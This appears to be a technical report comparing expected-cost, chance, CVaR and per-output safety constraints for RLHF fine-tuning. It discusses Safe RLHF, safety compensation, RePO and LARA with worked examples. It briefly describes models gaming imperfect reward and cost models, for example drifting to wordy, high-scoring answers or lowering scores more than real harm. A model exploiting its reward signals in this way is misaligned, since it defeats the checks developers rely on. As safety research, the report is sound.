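# Expected-cost, per-output and tail-risk safety constraints for language models

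## What a safety constraint in fine-tuning bounds

A large language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. Developers first train the model on a very large body of documents, then fine-tune it by training it further to give useful answers to requests. A model trained only to be useful will also help people who want to do damage. Some fine-tuning methods therefore make answers more helpful subject to a safety constraint, which is a limit on how harmful the outputs may be.

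A safety constraint in fine-tuning usually limits the average harm of a model's outputs. That average can stay low even when a handful of outputs do great damage. A constraint can instead limit how often outputs exceed a set level of harm, or how bad the worst outputs may be. A model can satisfy one of these limits and badly violate another.

### Reward, cost and the reference model

Researchers treat the model as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to move the policy towards what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling responses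 and rating each with the reward model. The reward model gives one number to the whole response, and in the standard set-up the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

The preferences are comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model $r$ learns scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula

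$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding five to every score leaves its predicted choices unchanged. This is harmless for a reward, which training only has to raise, but it is a problem for a limit, because "stay below zero" means nothing when the scale's zero is arbitrary.

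Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *Safe RLHF* when they trained a second model, the cost model, to score harm. Their crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a thorough answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also marked each response as safe or unsafe, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. An extra term in the training loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The resulting cost score $c(x,y)$ is higher for more harmful responses and negative for responses that the cost model classes as safe.

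A further ingredient keeps the policy near its starting point. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and hard optimisation tends to end up in the places where it errs. Lambert describes the typical course: the training score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines, for instance because the model has drifted towards confident, wordy responses that score well and help no more than before. To restrain this, the objective subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before this stage of training:

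$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of training prompts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the new model. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows when the new model gives high probability to responses that were very unlikely under the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

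If the reference model is reasonably safe, the KL penalty probably helps limit harm from common outputs, but it does very little about rare ones because the divergence is an average. Suppose the reference model gives some dangerous kind of response once in 100,000 outputs, and training raises that to once in 10,000 while leaving the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. The divergence is then about 0.00014, which is negligible compared with the divergence caused by the changes that fine-tuning makes on purpose. The penalty also does nothing to remove dangerous responses that the reference model already produces.

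So the limit on harm has to enter separately. Almost every method in this field fits one template:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(C_\pi) \le d,$$

where $C_\pi$ is the cost of an output, $d$ is the limit, and $\rho$ is some rule that turns costs into a single number. Most of the disagreement is about $\rho$.

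### Five summaries of a random cost

The cost of an output is random because the prompt is drawn from some population of prompts and the model then samples a response. The same prompt can bring a refusal on one try and dangerous instructions on the next. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines $C_\pi$ as the random variable that results from drawing a prompt, drawing a response from $\pi$ and scoring the pair. A policy therefore has a distribution of costs, and the template needs a rule for reducing that distribution to the one number an inequality can bound.

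The quantile function $Q(q)$ gives the cost at the point a share $q$ of the way through all outputs, ranked from least to most costly. The summaries in use, listed below, treat high costs as bad. In them, $\tau$ is the severity threshold above which an output counts as a violation, and $\alpha$ is the tail fraction, the small share of worst outputs under consideration.

| Summary | In words | In symbols | Constraint |
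|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average cost over all outputs | $\mathbb{E}[C]$ | expected-cost constraint: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | share of outputs that cost more than $\tau$ | $P(C > \tau)$ | chance constraint: $P(C > \tau) \le \alpha$ |
| Value at risk (VaR) | cost level that only the worst $\alpha$ share exceeds | $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{t : P(C \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}$ | $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le \tau$ |
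| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average cost of the worst $\alpha$ share | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(q)\,dq$ | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ |
| Maximum | highest cost of any possible output | $\max_{x,y} c(x,y)$ | per-output constraint: $c(x,y) \le d$ for every $x$ and $y$ |

Two of these rows state the same restriction, because at most a share $\alpha$ of outputs costs more than $\tau$ exactly when the value at risk (VaR) is no higher than $\tau$. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) use this equivalence in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* to connect chance constraints with CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues write both the mean and CVaR as weighted averages of the quantiles, where the mean weights them all equally and CVaR puts all its weight on the top $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, CVaR moves from the mean to the maximum.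 For any $\alpha$ in between, VaR is at most CVaR, which is at most the maximum.

Conventions for tail-risk measures vary between papers. Finance papers tend to label a measure by the share of outcomes it leaves out, so their 0.99-CVaR has $\alpha = 0.01$ here. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards, where low values are bad, so it averages the lowest $\alpha$ share.

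Each of the summaries has a history outside machine learning. The mean comes from constrained Markov decision processes, the framework that Dai and colleagues start from. In such a process, an agent takes a series of actions, collects rewards and costs, and may use only policies whose expected total cost stays under a threshold. In the usual language-model set-up, the only action is a single response to a prompt, so the expected total cost is $\mathbb{E}[C]$. The mean is still the default. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, presents the expected-cost problem as the base case and describes the rest as follow-up work.

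*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the term "chance constraints" for problems of planning under uncertainty. In a later paper, Charnes and Cooper described the method as one that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits". Nemirovski and Shapiro call it a compromise. Ideally, the constraint would hold for every value the uncertain data could take, but that may be too costly or impossible.

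CVaR became a practical tool through portfolio management. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted an alternative to VaR, already a very popular risk measure, partly because VaR can rate two combined portfolios as riskier than the sum of their separate risks. They also found a way to optimise CVaR without computing VaR first. Their first definition, the expected loss given that the loss is beyond VaR, assumes that no single loss value has positive probability. Harm from a language model violates that assumption, since nearly all outputs may cause exactly zero harm. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to such cases. The integral in the table also covers them, because when many outputs share the same cost at the edge of the tail, it counts only enough of them to fill the share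 $\alpha$.

### Two models with the same mean harm

Two invented models illustrate the differences. Let $H$ be the harm an output does, in a unit of severity that we assume, for now, everyone accepts.

| | Harmful outputs | Harm of each | All other outputs | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0 | $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$ |
| Model B | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0 | $0.00001 \times 10{,}000 = 0.1$ |

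Suppose Model A occasionally gives bad advice that wastes someone's afternoon, while Model B almost never misbehaves but very occasionally helps with something gravely harmful. If B's failures are a thousand times rarer than A's and a thousand times worse, the two models have the same mean harm, so either both meet a limit on mean harm or both violate it.

The example deliberately uses only nonnegative harm values, so a harmless output cannot offset a harmful one. Cost scores do go below zero, so their average can also hide harm through safety compensation, where very safe responses offset unsafe ones. The trade between rarity and severity exists even without this effect.

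Rockafellar and Uryasev name 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual tail levels in finance, which correspond to the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of outcomes. Model B's grave outputs make up a thousandth of the worst 1%.

### The cost score is a proxy for harm

The table above is in units of harm, but training uses the cost $c(x,y)$. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that human comparisons arise from an unknown true cost function $c^*$, which a trained cost model estimates. The estimate can be wrong, which is a problem when verifying a constraint. Even a perfect estimate would not be on the scale of harm, because the paper assumes that $c^*$ lies between $-C^{\max}$ and $C^{\max}$ for some constant $C^{\max}$, while harm is never negative and has no obvious upper limit.

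The cost scores get their scale from the Bradley–Terry formula. A gap of 3 between two scores means that people pick the higher-scoring response as the more harmful one about 95% of the time, and a gap of 5 means about 99%. The gap measures how reliably people agree on which response is worse, not how much worse it is.

For the two models, suppose harmless outputs score 0, A's harmful outputs score 3, and B's score 8, a gap wide enough that people nearly always recognise B's as worse. These scores are made up, but comparisons can produce scores like them. The mean cost score is then 0.03 for Model A and 0.00008 for Model B, so B would appear about 375 times safer under an expected-cost constraint, even though the two models do equal harm on average. To preserve the true ratio of a thousand to one, B's harmful outputs would have to score 3,000, and no collection of human comparisons could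 support a gap of that size.

The mean and CVaR add scores up, so they depend on the spacing between scores on this scale. A chance constraint depends only on which outputs score above $\tau$, so rescaling the scores and $\tau$ together leaves the count unchanged as long as the order is preserved. The same goes for a limit on the maximum. This is an advantage of threshold-based limits when the scores come from rankings, but they have it because they discard the information about severity that distinguishes A from B.

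### Averaging over prompts and over responses

"One output in 100" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, or that one prompt in 100 produces a harmful response every time. The mean is the same in both cases because averaging the responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts gives the same figure as averaging all the responses together.

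Pooling prompts makes a large difference to CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues pool all prompts into one cost distribution. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the responses to each prompt, then take the mean over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50 always draws a response of cost 5, every other response costs 0, and $\alpha$ is 2%. The pooled CVaR is 5, since the worst 2% of outputs are the responses to the bad prompts. The prompt-by-prompt version gives 5 on each bad prompt and 0 on the others, which averages to 0.1. If the same harmful responses were spread evenly, with a 2% chance on every prompt, both versions would give 5. The prompt-by-prompt figure is never higher than the pooled one, because pooling lets the worst share of outputs come entirely from the worst prompts.

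All of these figures are relative to $D$, the prompts the developer trained on. A user who finds one of the bad prompts in the first case gets the harmful response on every attempt, whatever the average over $D$ is.

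## The expected-cost constraint and the severe outputs it permits

The limit on average cost started out as a substitute for a stricter one. When Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF in 2023, they wanted every response to be safe, and they first wrote the problem that way:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y.$$

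This is a per-output constraint with the limit at the cost model's safe boundary. They gave it up because training samples only a few responses to each prompt, and reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response is safe. They trained with the expected-cost constraint instead, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. They write it as $\mathbb{E}[c] + d \le 0$, so a positive $d$ in their paper corresponds to a negative limit in this report. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates the problem with the sign used here.

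Dai and colleagues fine-tuned in three rounds, with the limit on average cost set at 0 in the first and at −3 in the other two. A negative limit requires the average to be below 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, which they hoped would give "control over the probability of generating harmful responses". How much control it gives depends on the shape of the cost distribution. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6, half the outputs are unsafe at a mean of 0 and 31% are unsafe at a mean of −3. The mean has to fall to −12 to reduce the unsafe share to about 2%. If the unsafe outputs instead form a small, separate cluster, lowering the costs of the other outputs can be enough to meet the limit, even if the cluster doesn't change.

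### How training enforces the limit

Safe RLHF turns the limit into a price. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one point of cost in points of reward. The price goes up while the average cost is above the limit and comes down once it is below. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts. Dai and colleagues sampled two responses to each, with extra randomness in the sampling so that the responses varied.
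2. The reward model and the cost model each give every finished response one number. Each token also incurs a KL penalty, half of which comes off the reward and half of which goes onto the cost.
3. The algorithm estimates how much each token raised or lowered the final reward, and does the same for the final cost.
4. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the model's weights. Tokens that raised the reward become more probable and tokens that raised the cost become less so. The reward counts with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and PPO limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.
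5. The multiplier moves according to $\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \eta\,\lambda\,(\bar{C} - d)$, where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent cost scores and $\eta$ is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

In the third round, for example, the limit was −3, the step size was 0.04 and $\lambda$ started at 1. An average cost of −1 would raise $\lambda$ to about 1.08, and an average of −5 would lower it to about 0.92.

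The multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the cost scores only through their average. If the model's refusals become more emphatic and their scores fall from −5 to −10, the average drops and $\lambda$ drops with it. This weakens the penalty on unsafe responses to other prompts, even though those responses haven't changed.

The penalty is also proportional to the score on both sides of zero. Lowering a refusal's score from −5 to −10 therefore improves the objective as much as lowering an unsafe response's score from 5 to 0. Nothing in the loop favours the second change, and the first may well be easier to learn.

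### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model built on the first LLaMA. Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful. After three rounds, that share had fallen to 2.45%. On the Elo scale, which converts pairwise wins into ratings, human judges put the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness.

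Not all of this is due to the constraint. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model by hand and added the prompts that worked to the training data, so the later models also had better data. A comparison with fixed weights is a cleaner test of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained seven models on $r - \nu c$ with $\nu$ fixed at values from 0.01 to 100. High and low values improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive $\lambda$.

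Labeling helpfulness and safety separately also seems to have helped. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Training the policy on the raw output of a safety classifier, without the comparisons, improved harmlessness much less.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the annotated dataset behind this line of work, shows the same kind of change in a plot of the full distribution of Alpaca-7B's cost scores on red-team prompts. After Safe RLHF, the distribution shifts to the left, toward lower costs.

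It is hard to tell from the 2.45% figure how severe the remaining failures are, because the crowdworkers labelled outputs only as safe or unsafe. A mildly offensive joke and working instructions for a weapon count the same. The failures could resemble those of Model A, those of Model B or some mixture. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the method's own limit.

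### Why the mean is convenient

The expected cost is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the policy gives to responses:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_\pi] = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c(x,y).$$

The expected cost is linear in the policy. If one policy has a mean cost of −4 and another a mean of 2, a system that chooses between them by a coin toss for each prompt has a mean of −1. Mixing two policies that meet the limit therefore always gives a third that meets it. The share of outputs above a cost threshold is also linear, because it is the mean of a cost redefined as 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The mean of the original cost has this property without any change to the cost model.

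Linearity matters because the other half of the problem, reward minus the KL penalty, is concave. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* works out what follows. One further assumption, called Slater's condition, is that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. This is usually easy to believe: *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives the example of a model that refuses harmful questions and is less helpful as a result. Strong duality then holds, meaning that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as the problem of finding the right price. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy is

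$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A search over all possible policies reduces to a search for one number. But the theory assumes that a policy can be any distribution over responses, while a real model can represent only the distributions its weights allow. The primal-dual paper acknowledges that the problem can become non-convex when the policy is a neural network.

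The formula also shows how the optimal policy can favor an unsafe response. Suppose one of two responses to the same prompt has a reward 4 points higher and a cost 6 points higher. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the extra cost subtracts 3 points, which leaves that response ahead by 1, so the optimal policy raises its odds relative to the safer response. A large enough reward can offset any cost here, whereas under a per-output limit no reward could make up for exceeding the limit.

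The expected cost is also easy to estimate. The average score of a batch is an unbiased estimate of the mean for the current policy, and computing it doesn't require sorting the scores or finding a quantile. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8, a batch of 128 responses typically gives the mean to within about 0.7, and a moving average is more accurate still.

This works well when the cost is spread over many outputs and badly when it is concentrated in a few. Suppose training could measure true harm and had to keep its mean below 0.05. Model B, with a mean of 0.1, violates the limit, but only about one in 780 batches of 128 outputs contains a harmful one. That batch averages about 78, and all the others average exactly zero. The multiplier would fall for hundreds of steps and then get one very large upward update. The estimate is still unbiased, but that is little help in a training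 run of ordinary length.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two prompts. The response to the first has a cost of −10, and the response to the second has a cost of 5. The mean cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

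Safe RLHF's training loss for the cost model treats $\sigma(c)$ as the probability that a response is more harmful than an imaginary one exactly on the safe boundary. That probability is 0.7% at a score of −5 and 0.005% at −10, so both responses are safe for practical purposes. Yet under the expected-cost constraint, lowering one response's score from −5 to −10 can offset raising another's from 0 to 5, where the probability is 99.3%. This trade makes no sense in terms of harm, because a refusal does no harm to begin with and a firmer refusal cannot undo harm done elsewhere.

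To see whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues chose sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near and below zero. On the last set, the model met the constraint before any safety training, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Fine-tuning it with Safe RLHF then did little to make it safer. Across five random seeds, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe in the last training steps. Their alternative, RePO, which gives no credit for costs below zero, left only a few unsafe responses.

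Peng and colleagues picked the prompts to produce this situation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common it is. It does show that the loop puts little pressure on the model to correct the problem once the average is low enough. Their main experiment used an ordinary test set. Safe RLHF lowered the mean cost of Llama3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model, from 7.51 to −6.92, well below both zero and the −3 margin that Dai and colleagues had used. Yet only 76.74% of its responses were safe, meaning they had a cost of zero or less. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had a mean cost of −12.50, and 90.58% of its responses were safe.

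In the Llama run, $\lambda$ had a floor of 1, so the penalty never faded away, which probably explains why the mean cost ended so far below the limit. Nearly a quarter of the responses were still unsafe. These percentages come from the same cost model that guided the training, so they may make the model look safer than it is. GPT-4o rated 45.91% of the Llama model's responses as safe, though on a mostly different set of prompts.

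### What a limit on mean harm guarantees

Safety compensation needs negative scores. If the cost were true harm $H$, which is never negative, a limit on the mean would guarantee something about severe outputs. Markov's inequality says that for any severity $t > 0$,

$$P(H \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[H]}{t}.$$

The bound holds because outputs with harm of at least $t$ contribute at least $t \cdot P(H \ge t)$ to the mean, and no other output contributes a negative amount. For a mean of 0.1, the bound compares with the two example models as follows.

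| Severity $t$ | Most outputs that can reach it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | none | none |

Model A meets the bound exactly at a severity of 10, and Model B meets it exactly at 10,000. Each is the worst case for its severity level, so the mean alone cannot give a better guarantee.

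This protection gets stronger as severity rises. A limit on mean harm also limits expected total harm, which is the mean multiplied by the number of outputs if harms simply add up. But using the mean to control the worst outputs also restricts minor failures. Suppose a developer wants harms of 10,000 or more to occur at most once in a billion outputs. Markov's inequality guarantees this only if the mean is at most 0.00001. Model A would then have to cut its minor failures from one in 100 outputs to one in a million, although none of them is nearly as severe as the harms the developer is worried about.

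Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, approach the same fact from the other side. They study models that developers fine-tune for a new task and that may lose some of their safety training along the way. Their measure of degradation is how much less probable the new model makes a known safe response, on a log scale. They prove that for a mean limit $\mu > 0$, a threshold $\tau > \mu$ and any violation rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some non-negative degradation $Z$ satisfies

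$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \mu \quad \text{and} \quad P(Z > \tau) \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{provided that } \alpha\tau < \mu.$$

The proof constructs a variable $Z$ that satisfies the mean limit $\mu$ but exceeds the threshold $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$. $Z$ equals $\tau + \varepsilon$ with probability $\alpha$ and zero otherwise, where $\varepsilon > 0$ is small enough that $\alpha(\tau + \varepsilon) \le \mu$. For instance, with a mean limit of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, 5% of safety examples can degrade by as much as 2 each if the rest don't degrade, because $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$.

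The condition $\alpha\tau < \mu$ cannot be relaxed, because if $\alpha\tau \ge \mu$, a share $\alpha$ of examples above $\tau$ would by itself push the mean over the limit. The proposition therefore shows that a mean limit allows any combination of violation rate and severity that Markov's inequality does not rule out. It assumes that $Z$ is never negative, which excludes safety compensation. In the usual averaged constraint that Entesari and Fazlyab criticise, degradation can be negative when fine-tuning makes a safe response more probable, so easy examples can also offset bad ones.

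With signed cost scores, Markov's inequality no longer applies. If there is no floor on the scores, a mean of zero is compatible with 99% of outputs costing 5, as long as the remaining 1% cost −495. A floor brings back a weaker bound. If no score is below $-K$, then $C + K$ is never negative, and applying Markov's inequality to it gives

$$P(C \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C] + K}{t + K} \qquad \text{for } t > -K.$$

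If the lowest possible cost is −10, a mean cost of zero allows up to two thirds of outputs to have a cost of 5 or more, and lowering the mean to −3 still allows up to 47%. If the range of possible costs is symmetric around zero, as the primal-dual paper assumes, half of all outputs can have the highest possible cost while the mean is zero.

### Later methods that keep the mean

Researchers still use the expected-cost constraint despite knowing about these problems. Like Dai and colleagues, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (October 2025) states the per-response problem but then constrains the mean cost instead. It describes the per-response problem as hard to solve with neural networks because the cost of every possible response has to stay below zero.

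The primal-dual method contributes a way to solve the relaxed problem by training two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs (a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself). It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which avoids the reward model by fitting the language model directly to human comparisons, using the ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's in place of a reward. The method first trains one model with DPO on helpfulness comparisons. It then trains a second on harm comparisons, using the first to supply the missing information about reward.

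In the full algorithm, human annotators judge each sampled response as safe or unsafe several times. The algorithm estimates the expected cost from these judgements and moves $\lambda$ up or down with the estimate. The paper proves that the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit shrinks towards zero with more rounds, more annotation and preference data that covers the relevant responses well.

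The guarantee covers only the mean of the distribution. The bound also applies only to the average over the algorithm's rounds, because the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from those of all its rounds. Some individual policies may therefore exceed the limit.

In the experiments, the basic version used fixed values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 4, since collecting human feedback during training is expensive. A second version adjusted $\lambda$ using an existing cost model. Both versions did better than every other method in the comparison on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, but Safe RLHF's third-round model did better than both on the safety test set. The main scores were average reward and average cost, so a method could have scored best even if it produced a few much worse responses.

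LARA, the July 2026 method from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, applies the constraint at inference time instead of during fine-tuning, so the language model's weights don't change. A developer samples responses to a small set of calibration prompts, scores them for reward and cost, and looks for the $\lambda$ at which the expected cost just meets the limit. Raising $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost of the optimal policy, so a binary search finds the value quickly. In use, the simplest variant samples several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

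For Llama-3.2-3B, the search selected $\lambda = 0.6$. Smaller values violated the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness while improving safety only a little. With this value, an unsafe response with a cost of 5 outscores a refusal with a cost of −5 whenever its reward is more than 6 points higher.

It is less clear whether the calibration made the responses safer in a way that other judges would notice. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from this variant, its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed between $\lambda = 0$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and a much higher value. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini merging the two qualities. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o-mini did rate harmlessness higher at higher $\lambda$ for methods that apply the score token by token, so it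 could detect some differences in safety. Selecting on a cost score may lower the score by more than it lowers the harm.

According to the paper's appendix, which cites *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* by the same first author, controlling only the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. LARA still constrains the expected cost, and its calibration depends on it because the binary search follows a slope equal to the limit minus the expected cost.

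## Constraints on every output and on the worst case

An acceptable average cost can hide bad responses, so a developer may want a stricter limit. It could require the average cost to be acceptable on each prompt separately, every response to be safe, or the model to stay safe on the prompts an attacker would choose. These limits are defined below with the safe boundary at zero.

| Demand | Constraint |
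|---|---|
| Safe on average for each prompt | $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[c(x,y)] \le 0$ for every $x$ |
| Safe every time | $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every $x$ and every $y$ the model can produce |
| Safe under the worst prompts | $\max_{D' \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D',\, y \sim \pi}[c(x,y)] \le 0$ |

In the last row, $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of prompt distributions that the developer wants to be prepared for.

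Suppose a model's responses to any given prompt have a cost of −5 on 99 tries out of 100 and 5 on the other. The average cost is −4.9, so the model is safe on average for every prompt, but a user who keeps pressing "regenerate" will eventually get an unsafe response. Another model might respond safely every time to every prompt in the training distribution $D$, which contains no poems, but comply with any harmful request written as a poem.

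A per-output limit can distinguish Model A from Model B, which a limit on mean harm cannot. If no output may do more than 100 units of harm, Model A passes, because its worst outputs do 10, and Model B fails. But because the limit restricts the severity of harm but not its frequency, a model that did 99 units of harm with every output would also pass, though its mean harm would be nearly a thousand times Model A's. A limit of zero would exclude that model, but it would also exclude Model A, because wasted afternoons would violate it just as grave failures do.

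### Charging only for unsafe responses

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which Peng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, returns to the per-output constraint that Dai and colleagues had given up. The abstract describes constraints "imposed on every prompt", but the formal definition covers every prompt-response pair, so it requires every response on the training distribution to be safe.

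RePO uses the rectified cost $c^+ = \max(c, 0)$. A refusal with a cost of −10 has a rectified cost of 0, and so does one with a cost of −1, while an unsafe response with a cost of 5 keeps its 5. Since the rectified cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if it is zero every time. The constraint on every output is therefore equivalent to a constraint on one average, $\mathbb{E}[c^+] = 0$. Peng and colleagues then prove that the constrained problem is equivalent to

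$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c^+].$$

If a policy has any chance of giving an unsafe response, $\mathbb{E}[c^+]$ is positive and the inner maximum is infinite, because $\lambda$ can grow without limit. If it has no such chance, the last term is zero for every $\lambda$, and only the usual objective remains. The solution is therefore the best policy among those that are always safe.

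One training step looks like this:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each response, as in Safe RLHF.
2. The algorithm separates the safe responses, which cost zero or less, from the unsafe ones.
3. Safe responses count only for their reward. Unsafe responses count for both reward and cost, weighted as in Safe RLHF.
4. PPO updates the model on both groups together.
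5. The penalty $\lambda$ goes up by a step size times the batch's average rectified cost, until it reaches a cap $\lambda_{\max}$.

In a batch with costs of −10, −4, 1 and 5, the average cost is −2, so Safe RLHF with a limit of zero would lower its multiplier. The average rectified cost is 1.5, so RePO with a step size of 0.1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15, and no later update lowers it.

PPO learns from advantages, which measure how much better or worse a token turned out than a second network, the critic, predicted. If the critic predicted a cost of 8 and the response has a cost of 5, the cost advantage is negative even though the response is unsafe. Applying the rectifier to the advantages would therefore drop some unsafe responses from the penalty, so RePO first splits the batch by the cost of each whole response.

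The results below are from Peng and colleagues' February 2025 revision of the paper. SACPO, the other baseline, aligns the model with DPO twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety.

| Starting model | Training | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
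| | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

RePO produced more safe responses than any other method tested, on both models and by both measures, without losing average reward. Its objective gives no credit for pushing costs below zero, but its mean cost on Alpaca-7B was still lower than Safe RLHF's, at −13.85 against −12.50. Training that turns unsafe answers into refusals probably makes other answers more cautious too.

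It is less certain how much of this is due to the rectifier. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, but in the Llama runs RePO's policy learning rate was also two and a half times Safe RLHF's. On Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF baseline was the public model from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds.

The trained models are still some way from being safe every time. The cost model that guided training classed 3.9% of RePO's responses as unsafe on Alpaca-7B and 8.5% on Llama3.2-3B. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were 28% and 31%, mostly on prompts that invite hateful, dangerous or malicious answers. Some of those responses may have scored low for being unhelpful, because GPT-4o was instructed to give higher scores to responses that followed the user's request.

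### What a capped penalty leaves in place

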